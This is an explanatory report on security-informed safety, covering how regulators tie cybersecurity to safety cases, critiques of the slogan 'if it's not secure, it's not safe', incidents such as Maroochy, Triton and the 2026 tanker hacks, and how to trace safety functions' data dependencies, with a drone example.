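# If a system is not secure, is it safe? How safety authorities link cybersecurity to safety assurance

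## What the claim says and where it came from

Safety engineers try to keep machines, vehicles and industrial plants from hurting people or damaging the environment. Security engineers try to keep attackers from interfering with systems. In this field, "security" usually means cybersecurity, the protection of computers and the data they run on. For decades, different people did these two jobs, under different standards and different regulators. Authorities for railways, aircraft, ships, process plants and medical devices increasingly expect an organisation that argues its system is safe to also address the possibility of an attack. Engineers express this idea with the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe".

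The slogan is short enough to mean several things, and a good deal depends on how one defines its two adjectives.

### The direction of harm

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) wrote in *Security-Informed Safety* that, broadly speaking, safety protects the environment from the system, and security protects the system from the environment. "Environment" here means everything outside the system, including people. A refinery poisoning the town next to it is a safety problem, while someone breaking into the refinery's computers, whether from the town or another continent, is a security problem. Bloomfield (2013) had already drawn the same contrast in *Security informed safety*, a talk at Cambridge that June.

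Bieder and Pettersen Gould point out in *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020) that academics also distinguish safety from security by intent, assigning accidents to safety and malicious acts to security. This distinction does not always match the one based on the direction of harm. A power surge that destroys a control computer is harm from the environment to the system, but nobody intended it. An intruder who makes a refinery release gas acts with intent, but the system harms the town around it.

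The gas release in that last case is a security failure. It is also a safety failure if safety covers harm from any cause, but if safety covers only accidents, the safety engineer is not responsible for it. This report uses the wider meaning, in which safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people or the environment, whatever the cause. Security is protection of a system, its data and its services against deliberate interference. Some engineers define safety more broadly still, as freedom from losses of every kind, which makes security a part of safety.

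The definitions of "safety" and "security" are worth checking in each new document. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how the two words are used in the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between them.

### The basic terms, on an infusion pump

An infusion pump is a bedside device that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Bloomfield and colleagues had this kind of device in mind for their worked example, and it is simple enough to illustrate most of the vocabulary.

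A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the pump delivering a strong painkiller faster than the doctor prescribed. Whether harm follows depends on the patient and on whether a nurse notices. A safety function is an action the system must perform to prevent a hazard or limit its effect. For example, the pump measures the flow and, if it is above the limit, stops the motor and sounds an alarm. In a chemical plant, a safety instrumented system does a similar job, using a separate set of sensors, logic and valves to bring the process to a safe state when ordinary control fails.

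Many pumps also receive dose limits over the hospital network. These limits are a data feed, which is information that a system receives from outside its boundary and acts on. An attacker could alter them. A threat is a person or group able and willing to attack, together with the way they might do it, such as an extortionist who gets into the network and raises the dose limits. If the pump loses the network, or staff stop trusting it, a nurse might key in the rate by hand and have a colleague check it. This way of working is a degraded mode if someone has assessed it in advance and found it safe.

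The hazard is still too much drug delivered too fast, even when the extortionist causes it. Bloomfield and colleagues say that, more generally, the hazards stay the same when security is considered, but engineers may have to reassess how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident, because they can no longer assume that the system's environment is benign.

The safety case has to account for this change. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the pump, the argument might start from the claim that it delivers its drug safely on a hospital ward. Smaller claims support that one: the design is sound, the staff know how to use the pump, the pump supplied matches the one the evaluators tested, and the arrangements for dealing with faults will go on working. Test results, analyses and service records then support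 each of these. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, however, safety cases often leave the environment implicit, and if an argument doesn't mention attackers, it in effect depends on there being none.

The duty holder is the organisation that the law makes responsible for showing that a system is safe. For a pump, that might be the manufacturer. On British railways, the organisation that must answer for an insecure signalling computer may not be the one that built it. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is a government body that advises on protecting national infrastructure. Its *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety* explains that the safety regulations put the duty on train operators, infrastructure managers and maintenance organisations. The regulations don't cover equipment suppliers, although no operator can guarantee safety without assurance from them.

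### Two professions

Safety management in energy, chemicals, transport and health care grew largely out of past incidents and accidents. Bieder and Pettersen Gould recount that security, by contrast, mostly meant defending the state against other states until the end of the Cold War, and that it concerned civilian companies mainly to the extent that they contributed to military defence. The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought security into the ordinary management of hazardous industries, where safety departments already had their own methods. Even at the same airport, security screeners and safety staff have different training and use different technology.

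That is a history of security in the broad sense, but the split within engineering looks much the same. Safety and security engineers grade their work on scales that look alike but measure different things. A safety integrity level (SIL) runs from 1 to 4 and expresses how reliably a safety function must work, with a numerical range of failure for each grade. A security level (SL), in the IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems, also runs from 1 to 4, but each grade specifies how capable an attacker the system must resist.

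British safety law also requires duty holders to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the point at which the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Bloomfield and colleagues expected demonstrating this for security risks to be "problematical".

Safety and security specialists also differ in how openly they share information. Safety specialists publish what went wrong so that others can avoid it, while security specialists worry about who is reading. NPSA warns rail companies that an analysis covering both subjects needs more confidentiality than safety staff are used to, since a list of threats and countermeasures could show an attacker which weaknesses remain. Yet security has its own demanding tradition of openness. In the Cambridge talk, Bloomfield suggested that the security ideas most radical for safety engineers might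 be open design, ease of recovery and Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

### Why separation once made sense

Safety engineers once had some reason to leave attackers out of a safety argument. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes older operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. These systems were isolated, ran proprietary control protocols and used specialised hardware and software. An attacker would probably have needed to reach the site and understand equipment that few people outside the trade had seen, so a safety engineer could reasonably leave that threat to site security. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, in a passage that NPSA quotes, recalls that it was acceptable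 for safety documents to make assumptions about security or exclude it from their scope.

Digital controls then replaced mechanical ones in engines and rotating machines because they performed better and cost less. Manufacturers moved to standard computers, operating systems and network protocols, and companies connected their plants to office networks and gave engineers remote access. NIST notes that these changes leave operational technology much less isolated than earlier systems, and that wireless links expose it to nearby attackers without physical access to it. Control systems also have long working lives, so a plant may still depend on machines whose designers never expected them to be connected to outside networks.

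In 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues rejected two old assurances about older safety systems: that they are immune to malicious software because they are specially built, and that they are protected by an "air gap", the absence of any connection to outside networks. They wrote that the air gap is often a myth, but gave no source. *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) repeated the remark and cited a Chatham House report on cybersecurity at nuclear facilities and evidence from the US Department of Homeland Security at a 2011 congressional hearing. The word "often" is right because some systems have no outside connection, so a duty holder has to check whether its own systems are connected.

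### From a workshop in Kiev to official guidance

Safety engineers had a duty to consider attackers before the slogan appeared. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, required them to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis.

The slogan appears in the subtitle of a paper that Bloomfield and colleagues presented at a workshop in Kiev in October 2013. Engineers have since tended to credit Bloomfield with it, but the paper's abstract attributes it to stakeholders who "are beginning to argue" it. The body of the paper uses the less absolute wording that safety systems operate in an open environment and "need to be secure in order to be safe". Most of the paper explains how to revise an existing safety case to account for attacks. A European research project supported the work, and the UK government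 and the rail industry had commissioned some of it, so officials had an interest in the idea from the beginning.

Three years later, Netkachova and Bloomfield wrote that a safety case is "incomplete and unconvincing without a consideration of the impact of security", a sentence that British authorities later took up. *Security-Informed Safety*, a related paper on smart devices by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, contains a narrower version of the slogan, limited to safety-critical systems: "if a safety-critical system isn't secure, it isn't safe".

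Official guidance then came through Adelard, the London consultancy where Bloomfield and Stroud worked. Bishop, also at Adelard, told a safety engineers' mailing list that the firm had produced a rail code for the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which later became NPSA. In *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3*, Bishop (2019) dated version 1.0 of the code to March of that year and thought it was not yet public. An undated Adelard notice, *CPNI publishes new security-informed safety page containing a range of useful guidance*, later announced the code's release along with a set of general guides.

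Security-informed safety, the term in all these titles, means making a safety case take explicit account of attack. The rail code excludes privacy, theft and confidentiality because they do not bear directly on safety, although they could lead to a safety problem indirectly, for example if stolen design documents help someone plan an attack. NPSA cautions readers not to quote the code as if it were a specification.

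NPSA's web page *Security-informed safety*, last updated on 27 January 2023, is the plainest official endorsement of the claim. It repeats word for word the 2016 sentence about incomplete and unconvincing safety cases, then adds that, "in other words", if it's not secure, it's not safe. The government has endorsed the idea, but it did not arrive at the wording independently. Bloomfield and Stroud are also among the rail code's four technical authors, though Network Rail, Siemens, the Department for Transport and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the code.

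"In other words" also joins two different claims. The slogan means that any insecure system is unsafe, while the sentence before it means only that a safety case is unacceptable if it ignores security. Suppose a pump has a weak password but also a mechanical stop that makes an overdose physically impossible. If we leave aside that an attacker could still halt the pump, which would be just as bad for some patients, the pump is a counterexample to the slogan taken literally. Its safety case could still take security into account by describing the password and explaining how the mechanical stop prevents an overdose. Whether the slogan is true is a separate question from who has endorsed it.

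The text of a video accompanying the NPSA page defines safety as relative freedom from harm due to random, unintentional acts, and security as freedom from harm due to deliberate ones. Read literally, these definitions would exclude an overdose caused by an attacker from safety, and it would be hard to explain why an insecure pump is unsafe. The slogan needs a wider meaning of safety that includes harm regardless of who caused it.

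*Security Informed Safety* (2025), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional body, notes that regulators expect attention to cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but that engineers still have little guidance on how to structure a joint argument for safety and security.

The slogan is hard to state in German and Chinese because each language uses one word for both safety and security (*Sicherheit* in German, *anquan* in Chinese). Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. Zhao reads the slogan as relating the two concepts without merging them. On that reading, "a security issue may defeat a safety argument", which is possible only if safety and security are different.

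## Whether the claim is true: the argument, the exceptions and the incidents

The slogan is easier to test as a series of steps. StJohn-Green, in *If it is not secure, it is not safe*, a paper for a conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, imagines a disgruntled employee who wants to make a storage tank overflow. Suppose the tank holds petrol. An ordinary control system runs the filling pump, and a separate safety instrumented system shuts the inlet valve if the level rises too far. The argument then has four premises and a conclusion:

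1. A safety function prevents the hazard. Here, the safety system shuts the valve before the tank overflows.
2. The function works only if its software and data are correct. The software must contain the right level limit, and the sensor must report the true level.
3. An attacker can change the software or the data.
4. No independent barrier remains. If the valve stays open, nothing beyond the attacker's reach will stop the petrol.
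5. So failure rates that engineers worked out from accidental faults no longer put an upper bound on the risk.

Each premise is a factual claim about one tank and may be false of another. The conclusion needs more explanation because it challenges how safety engineers ordinarily do their calculations.

Safety engineers estimate how often a safety function will fail from records of how often similar parts have failed. StJohn-Green lists the assumptions behind these estimates: the system changes little over time, parts fail at random and independently of one another, and the people who work with the system are honest and mean well. An attacker can violate all of these assumptions at once, for example by rewriting the control logic, or by making pumps surge while sensors give false readings.

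Let *p* be the probability that an accidental fault stops the function from working when it is needed, and *q* the probability that an attacker has disabled it by then. The total probability of failure is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and *q* is 1 in 100, the total is about 0.011, or eleven times the figure in the safety calculation. Even if better sensors and valves reduced *p* to zero, the total would still be 0.01. An attacker can also start the overfilling, so the emergency and the failure no longer coincide only by chance. The attacker may also disable several barriers together.

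These numbers are invented, and nobody has good records for estimating *q*. If *q* were one in a million, the original calculation would hardly change. The argument therefore shows only that the accidental failure rate can't establish that the tank is safe. This is a weaker claim than the slogan, since the tank might still be safe.

StJohn-Green thinks that, with modern equipment, it is very hard to avoid the conclusion by proving that nobody can change the software. An engineer could work out what a panel of relays would do by following the wires. A programmable controller, however, depends on chips, compilers and libraries of borrowed code, and the designers at each level tend to assume that the level below is perfect. If a program doesn't check whether incoming data fits the space set aside for it, the excess may overwrite unrelated parts of its memory. The engineer who installed the controller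 may never learn of this flaw, but an attacker might find and use it.

An attacker can also add things that were never in the design, such as a wireless link on a USB stick. StJohn-Green argues that engineers therefore can't show that an attack tree, a diagram of the ways to attack a system, is complete. Restricting access makes the third premise less likely to hold, but engineers can seldom rule it out for a function that runs on software.

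### Three readings of the slogan

The claim is false on its strictest reading, that any insecurity makes a system unsafe. The infusion pump with a mechanical stop was one counterexample. A simpler one is a refinery whose canteen has an insecure website. The website doesn't make an explosion at the refinery more likely, provided it has no route to the plant.

Another problem with the strict reading is that it implies no system has ever been safe, since security engineers generally assume that no protection is perfect and every system is therefore insecure to some degree. A defender can reasonably reply that safety is also a matter of degree, because it means freedom from *unacceptable* risk, and that "secure" should mean "secure enough". But if that means "secure enough for the system to be safe", the slogan is true by definition, and engineers can't use it to decide how much security a system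 needs. Someone has to set that level on other grounds.

On a different reading, which NPSA attached to the slogan, a safety case is incomplete if it leaves out security. This reading is about the argument for safety, not the system itself. If safety covers harm from any cause, a safety case that doesn't cover attackers omits a cause. This is true even for a machine with no digital parts, although its safety case may need only a sentence stating that it has none.

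The counterexamples don't refute this reading, but it requires less than people may suppose. A system can be safe even though its safety case is badly written. A duty holder could also add a thorough chapter on attacks to the safety case but leave the valve controller on an open network, so that the document covers security and the tank is no safer.

The third reading is that a system's safety is limited by the security of whatever that safety depends on. This generalises the argument about the petrol tank, and it is the most useful reading for practitioners because it separates what needs protecting, such as the level limit and the sensor, from what doesn't, such as the canteen website.

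"Depends" must mean "depends on the software alone", though. If a mechanical float would stop the filling anyway, compromised software isn't enough to make the tank overflow. What the attacker can do to the data also matters. If the level readings stop arriving, the safety system can shut the valve and the company loses a delivery, but if the attacker makes the readings too low, the tank overflows. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait, so for some of its functions a blocked signal may be as dangerous as a false one.

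"Only as safe as" is also loose wording, because security and safety have no common scale. The phrase works better as a warning that weak security may undo a strong safety design than as a formula.

### Mechanical barriers and confined parts

A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel overcomes the spring, and no network message can hold it closed. For a vessel with a suitable relief valve, the fourth premise is therefore false and the argument fails, at least for the risk of bursting under pressure.

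The valve does not protect against an overflowing tank or a toxic leak elsewhere. Engineers also sized it for the worst rise in pressure they considered credible. StJohn-Green warns that conditions the original analysis dismissed may become realistic when an attacker is involved. If an attacker could cause a greater rise in pressure than any accidental fault would, the valve might be too small. So engineers should check mechanical barriers against deliberate misuse too, even though hackers can't reprogram them.

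Some would argue that a system can contain insecure components without becoming unsafe, if its designers constrain what those components can affect. Hankin, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, reported this objection in *The interaction between safety and security* (2017) and noted that the commentators who doubt whether an insecure system can be safe come mostly from the security sector.

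That is right in principle, and much good engineering depends on it, but saying that a system is confined is a claim about security, and somebody has to check it. Holt's *When the Hacker Comes Aboard* describes a container ship on which the monitoring company CyberOwl found remote-access malware on the business computers. The computers that calculate how to load and balance the cargo were improperly connected to the same network. CyberOwl's chief executive, Russell Kempley, said there was no evidence that the attacker meant to reach the cargo system, and that several barriers still stood between the malware and physical harm. The ship was apparently safe, but it had fewer barriers than its operator would have thought.

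StJohn-Green also doubts that a company can connect a system already certified as safe to a network and protect it with a separate layer of security. Sound security includes detecting an intruder who has got past that layer and recovering afterwards, and adding those abilities changes the system that was certified.

### Secure systems that hurt people

Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer, argues in Control Global's *Secure-by-design is not the same as safe-by-design* that even a secure system can be unsafe. He cites an iPhone app that communicated with insulin pumps. The app kept crashing, and the phone kept restarting it. The extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pumps' batteries until they shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By 15 April 2024 there were 224 reported injuries. According to Weiss, the app and the pump were secure and the vendor had tested their cybersecurity.

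Weiss refutes the claim "if it's secure, it's safe", which is the converse of the slogan. The slogan itself claims only that security is necessary for safety, and Weiss doesn't refute that. Refuting the converse is still useful, because an organisation with a new security budget may start to act as if security were enough to make a system safe. Weiss's broader criticism is that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, promotes secure design without understanding how the physical parts of a control system interact.

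Another of Weiss's examples is less convincing. Removing a cap on an electric-vehicle charging cable gives access to the temperature sensors, and an attacker could falsify their output so that the cable overheats. Weiss calls the charger "ostensibly cyber-secure", but a charger whose sensors anyone can tamper with isn't secure in any sense that matters for safety. Its makers protected the network and overlooked the data the safety function acts on, which is the mistake to avoid under the third reading.

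Weiss also uses "cyber incident" to mean any failure of electronic communication that affects a control system, intentional or not. He says such incidents have harmed and killed thousands of people. That total includes accidents, so it does not indicate how many people attackers have hurt.

### Whether safety systems should be on a network

If engineers can't rule out the third premise, they might decide not to put safety functions on networked software. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) raised this possibility for process plants in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*. They wrote that not everything that can be done with the technology should be done, and gave the example of putting a safety instrumented system online.

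Some vendors say a plant can combine its safety and control systems and still keep the two independent enough. StJohn-Green and Wetherill argue that this claim depends on assumptions about undiscovered flaws and unidentified attackers, including future ones. They add that, after an attack on one such system, at least one vendor advised customers not to leave the safety system permanently connected to the control network.

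In a later paper, StJohn-Green treats this as an ethical question for the whole profession. Engineers' methods lag behind the technology, so some advanced equipment may be unfit for safety work because nobody yet knows how to make it safe and secure enough. StJohn-Green doubts that any engineer could tell a court where the limit lies.

Connecting a safety system can improve safety as well as bring commercial benefits. Diagnostic data from the system may reveal a failing sensor weeks before the sensor is needed. StJohn-Green also wants systems to be easier to observe so that staff can spot faults and intruders, and observing them usually means sending data somewhere. One compromise is a link that can physically carry data only out of the safety system. StJohn-Green suggests restricting some technologies and routing digital communications through a few points where engineers can scrutinise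 them closely. It seems fair to expect whoever wants the connection to justify it, particularly where a simple hard-wired trip would do the same job.

### Maroochy, 2000

Attackers had caused environmental harm through a control system well before anyone coined the slogan. Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, had just installed a computer system to monitor and control its sewage pumping stations by radio. Pumps then stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2025), a report from CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial equipment, dates these faults from late January to 23 April 2000.

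Vitek Boden, who had worked for the system's supplier and had failed to get a job with the council, caused the incident by sending unauthorised radio commands on at least 46 occasions. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Maroochy Water Breach*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, he at one point locked an investigator out of the network, leaving the investigator unable to see the system's state or control it.

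About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, and harmed marine life. Computerwoche's *Conference tackles critical infrastructure issues* gives the spill as "millions of litres", which conflicts with the other accounts. It puts the clean-up at about A$13,000 and extra monitoring and security at A$176,000. A court sentenced Boden to two years in prison. There are no reports that the sewage injured anyone.

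Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, describe Boden's attack as an intentional, targeted attack by a knowledgeable person. Boden knew the equipment and used the system's own commands, so keeping the system off the internet would have made no difference. The system was also newly installed, which may have helped to hide the attack, since engineers expect a new system to have faults.

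### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of parts of a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a journalist at *Wired*, drove it on a highway near St Louis. Greenberg had agreed to the experiment. The researchers were miles away and got in over the mobile phone network, through the car's entertainment system.

The Jeep's entertainment system was not meant to control the car, but a chip connected it to the internal network on which the car's computers exchange messages. The researchers replaced the chip's software so that it would send messages they chose. They disengaged the transmission, so the accelerator had no effect. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes at low speed, and the Jeep slid into a ditch. The case matters to anyone relying on confinement because the barrier between the entertainment system and the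 brakes was software that an outsider could rewrite.

Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to update their software, and Sprint, the mobile network operator, blocked the route the researchers had used. Fiat Chrysler said it had found no defect and knew of no injuries, but it still used a safety recall to correct a security weakness. The researchers, who had spent a long time studying the vehicle, demonstrated that a remote attacker could create a hazard on the road, but not whether anyone would want to.

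### Triton, 2017

In 2017 intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and loaded malware, later known as Triton, into its Schneider Electric Triconex controllers. This system corresponds to the one that shuts the valve in the petrol tank example. The controllers have a physical key switch that can prevent changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes.

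Each controller runs three processors in parallel and compares their results, in case one fails. StJohn-Green infers that a mistake by the attackers triggered this check and exposed them. The plant shut down automatically in June and again in August, and nothing exploded or leaked. Staff didn't recognise the June shutdown as an attack, and the intruders kept their access for about two more months.

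Safety engineering contributed to the good outcome, since a feature meant for random faults happened to catch a deliberate change, but the attackers' error contributed at least as much. StJohn-Green thinks nobody would put so much time and skill into undermining a safety system except as a means to some larger end, such as a major accident. That is a plausible inference from the effort involved, but the intruders may have wanted a capability to hold in reserve. StJohn-Green says elsewhere in the paper that some attackers prepare in this way for future political or military use.

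In 2022 US prosecutors made public an indictment of an employee of a Russian research institute over the attack.

### Two oil tankers, 2026

The most recent case is also the least clear. On 21 August 2026, a team from the US Coast Guard and the FBI boarded a foreign-flagged tanker in the Gulf of Mexico because of indications that its network had been compromised. The team included a vessel inspector and cyber specialists from both agencies, according to Greig (2026) in *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’*. Officials boarded a second tanker three days later. The agencies said there were "no reports of operational disruptions, vessel instability, physical danger to crews, or environmental impacts".

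Other claims go further. Unnamed sources in ABC News' *Coast Guard, FBI investigating after 2 oil tankers bound for US hit* (2026) said that the first ship was in the Strait of Gibraltar when hackers attacked it, and that it lost communications for over 30 hours. If so, the agencies must have used "operational disruptions" in a narrow sense. Greig relays a claim by Mehr, an Iranian government-backed outlet, that a crew member of the VL Prosperity said the attackers had been able to raise the engine speed. No official has confirmed this.

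According to gCaptain's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026), however, unnamed US officials told Bloomberg in October that investigators had found evidence of access to the VL Prosperity's propulsion system. The officials said the breach happened near the Texas coast, but they did not know how long the hackers had access or what they could have controlled. The FBI responded by resending its earlier statement. Svante Einarsson of DNV, a firm that advises on ship safety, told Bloomberg that losing functions on a ship with a hazardous cargo would be the worst case, but that most ships have backup systems.

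The public evidence indicates that hackers got into two ships' networks, and perhaps into one ship's propulsion controls, but caused no known physical harm. It doesn't show whether the fallback systems prevented an accident or whether the hackers never tried to cause one.

By late November, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that attackers had hit as many as 50 ships and that US officials suspected Iran, with Russia as another possibility. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Al-Monitor's *US eyes Iran as possible culprit in dozens of new cyberattacks* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *WSJ Report* (2026) adds that the VL Prosperity passed a cyber screening and returned to normal operations, and that a Trump administration official called the attacks "little more than a minor nuisance".

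### What the incidents reveal about frequency

These cases show that attackers, including some that are not governments, can interfere with safety-related systems, but the cases are nearly useless for estimating *q*.

Nobody knows how many attacks are missing from the record. StJohn-Green says attacks are under-reported because victims may not notice an intruder and neither victim nor attacker gains from publicity. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) reported that no comprehensive public compilation of incidents was available, twenty years after Maroochy. There is also no count of systems that were exposed but not attacked, which is needed to calculate an incident rate.

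Even a complete record would contain too few attacks to show how often to expect them. StJohn-Green knew of one well-documented attack on a safety instrumented system. If such attacks happened at random, a single event would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 over the same period. But attacks don't happen at random, because attackers copy one another, respond to wars and reuse the same weakness on many targets. One widely shared flaw can therefore lead to many attacks in a year that would otherwise have had few. On 4 September 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard and FBI warned in *Fortinet FortiGate Vulnerabilities* that state-backed attackers were exploiting flaws in a brand of network security device that many ships and ports use.

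Official counts have similar problems. Holt reports that the Coast Guard recorded 42 cyber incidents in US marine transportation in 2025, up from 36 in 2024, and concludes that the trend is worsening. That may be right, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of six if the underlying rate were constant. Holt also notes that 62% of the Coast Guard's cyber missions included operational technology, up from 46% the year before. This increase describes the Coast Guard's own work and doesn't necessarily mean that attackers targeted operational technology more often.

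In the public record, accidents have done far more damage than attacks. None of the four attack cases here is known to have physically injured anyone, while the crashing insulin-pump app alone was linked to 224 reported injuries. An engineer with a limited budget has some reason to fix the app first. But the absence of injuries is weak evidence about the worst that attackers could do, since people at the Saudi plant escaped injury partly because the attackers made a mistake.

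## Finding the safety functions that depend on outside data

Weak security can make a system unsafe only through something its safety depends on, so a duty holder has to find those dependencies before deciding what to protect. Engineers start with the list of safety functions, which the ordinary safety analysis should already contain. They trace each function's data backwards, asking what the function reads before it acts, where that information comes from, and what the source relies on. They can stop when they reach something that needs no outside data, such as a float in a tank, or a supplier whose performance they can check.

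For each data feed along the way, they ask what the function would do if the data were wrong, late, missing or forged. The answers can differ a lot, even for one feed. The infusion pump can probably keep using yesterday's dose limits if today's are late. But if someone has multiplied the limits by ten, they no longer protect the patient, and the pump's screen may still look normal.

Security teams often start instead with an inventory of computers and software, which is also worth having. *Cyber Security Guidance for Innovators* (2024), from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, cites a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of Java code. Many organisations had no record of where they used it and spent huge sums finding out. But an inventory doesn't show which items matter for safety. Working back from the function identifies those items, including some that few people think of as safety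 equipment, such as the clock a computer uses to judge how old a message is.

### Four properties of the data

The CAA's *Safety and Security of Cloud Computing* (CAP 3254) applies this kind of tracing to drones, air traffic management and spacecraft. Cloud services run in data centres that usually belong to another organisation, and users reach them over a network. The second edition, from October 2026, is guidance and does not change existing certification rules, but the CAA has said that it may later link the document to its requirements for air traffic services.

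The guidance names four properties that safety and security both need:

- **Integrity:** data, software and behaviour stay accurate and complete, and nobody changes them without authority.
- **Availability:** services, links and computing power are there when an operation needs them.
- **Authenticity:** the system can verify users, devices and services.
- **Timeliness:** information arrives within the time that the safety argument assumes.

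Data lack integrity when they are wrong, availability when they are missing, authenticity when they are forged and timeliness when they are late. Security courses usually teach confidentiality, integrity and availability instead, and the CAA also used those three in 2024. Its newer guidance considers confidentiality only where a leak could help someone attack the system later. That seems right for safety work, since an eavesdropper who learns an aircraft's position doesn't directly endanger anyone.

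Adding timeliness is the more important change. The CAA notes that a long delay can have the same effect as an outage, even while every computer is working. An unnoticed delay can be worse, because a pilot who sees a blank screen knows to look elsewhere, while a position from 20 seconds ago looks the same as a current one.

### Layers, and the services underneath them

The CAA divides a typical system into three layers. The edge layer is the equipment on or near the vehicle, which handles urgent jobs such as stabilising a drone or avoiding a collision. The communication layer is the ground and satellite links. The cloud layer stores and analyses data from many vehicles and sends back advice or instructions. The edge must keep a moving vehicle safe "even if everything else is on fire", so engineers need to know which safety functions would stop working if the links or the cloud failed.

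The CAA asks operators to map each cloud application to the functions it supports and to assess what happens if the application degrades, sends corrupt data, runs late or stops. An application's importance depends on how much the safety argument relies on it, so a planning tool that controls nothing may still matter for safety. If a dispatcher uses the tool to decide whether a drone may take off, a false "all clear" can put the drone in danger.

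Diagrams of the layers tend to leave out the services that all the layers share, such as those that check identities, issue keys and certificates, provide accurate time, and turn internet names into addresses. A certificate links a cryptographic key to its owner and expires on a set date. If nobody renews it, equipment may refuse a connection that would otherwise work.

Shared services can also defeat redundancy. Suppose an operator uses two cloud companies, each of which is down one-thousandth of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once about one-millionth of the time. But if both rely on one login service that is down one ten-thousandth of the time, the operator loses access to both for about a hundred times as long. The CAA therefore expects anyone who claims independence to look for shared logins, telecommunications, software suppliers and management systems.

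### Service agreements as safety evidence

A trace often ends at a contract. The safety argument may assume that traffic data arrive within two seconds, and the only support for this may be the supplier's service level agreement, which states the performance the customer can expect. The CAA says operators must treat these agreements as "assurance artefacts rather than commercial conveniences". This means matching each safety assumption to something measurable in the agreement, such as the maximum delay, the age of the data or the recovery time after a fault. The agreement should also cover notice of changes, incident reporting and the right to audit.

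Ordinary commercial targets aren't enough for this, and a refund for missing one doesn't make a flight safer. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. That could be one long outage or more than 500 outages of five seconds each, which would affect a drone in flight very differently. The supplier might also count the service as available when its data arrive too late to use.

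The operator remains responsible for showing that the whole system is safe. If the agreement can't support an assumption, the CAA expects the operator to compensate in the design, for example with more capability on board or a degraded mode. This will probably happen often, because a small drone company has little bargaining power with a large cloud provider. Even a generous agreement records only what the supplier promises, so the operator also needs to measure performance in service. The operator can't learn much from either about what an attacker could do.

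### An illustrative example: a drone and a light aircraft

The figures in this example are invented. A drone is flying at 25 metres per second, out of its pilot's sight, and a light aircraft approaches head-on at 60 m/s, so they close at 85 m/s. The drone has no way to detect the aircraft itself and relies on a cloud service for traffic positions. When the service reports an aircraft within 1,500 m, the drone starts an avoidance manoeuvre. The manoeuvre takes 12 seconds, during which the gap may shrink by 12 × 85 = 1,020 m. That leaves 480 m, which the two cover in about 5.6 seconds. If the reported position is older than that, the drone can't finish the manoeuvre in time.

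In general, the maximum age of the data is

*A* = (*D* − *M*) / *v* − *T*

where *D* is the warning distance, *M* the distance the drone must keep from the aircraft, *v* the closing speed and *T* the time the manoeuvre takes. The 5.6 seconds assumes that *M* is zero, which no sensible designer would accept. Keeping 150 m clear reduces the limit to 3.9 seconds. The limit also depends heavily on speed. With *M* back at zero, an aircraft flying at 90 m/s leaves only one second, and above 100 m/s even instant data come too late. The operator must then warn from further away or keep the drone out of airspace that fast aircraft use.

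Age here means the time since the aircraft's position was measured. If a server receives a position three seconds late and stamps it with the current time, the drone will treat it as new. The data also ages between updates, so a service that reports every two seconds uses up two of the 3.9 seconds before any network delay.

For remote commands, the CAA gives a rule that a vehicle should obey only if the command is fresh, has a valid signature, comes from an authorised source and meets the time budget. Otherwise the vehicle stays in a conservative mode of its own. Adapted to this drone's traffic data, the rule is to reject a message if:

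1. its signature is invalid, or its sender has no authority to supply traffic data;
2. the drone has already received it, which suggests that someone is replaying old traffic;
3. its age plus the largest likely clock error exceeds 3.9 seconds, or its timestamp is further in the future than clock error could explain; or
4. its content is physically impossible, such as an aircraft that has jumped five kilometres in a second.

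When a drone rejects a bad traffic message, it should also treat the traffic feed as lost, because otherwise it may continue towards an aircraft. Commands don't need this extra step, since a drone that ignores a bad command just continues its flight. The drone should also treat silence as a loss of the feed, since an empty sky and a broken link both produce no traffic reports. The service can help the drone distinguish the two by sending a signed status message about every second, even when there is no traffic. If the drone receives no valid update for 3.9 seconds, it enters its degraded mode.

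That degraded mode might be to descend to a height that other aircraft seldom use and land at a site whose location is stored on board. If the descent takes 30 seconds, another aircraft could close 2,550 m, which is more than the warning distance. For this mode to work, the operator would need traffic data out to about 3 km or some other barrier, such as flying low from the start.

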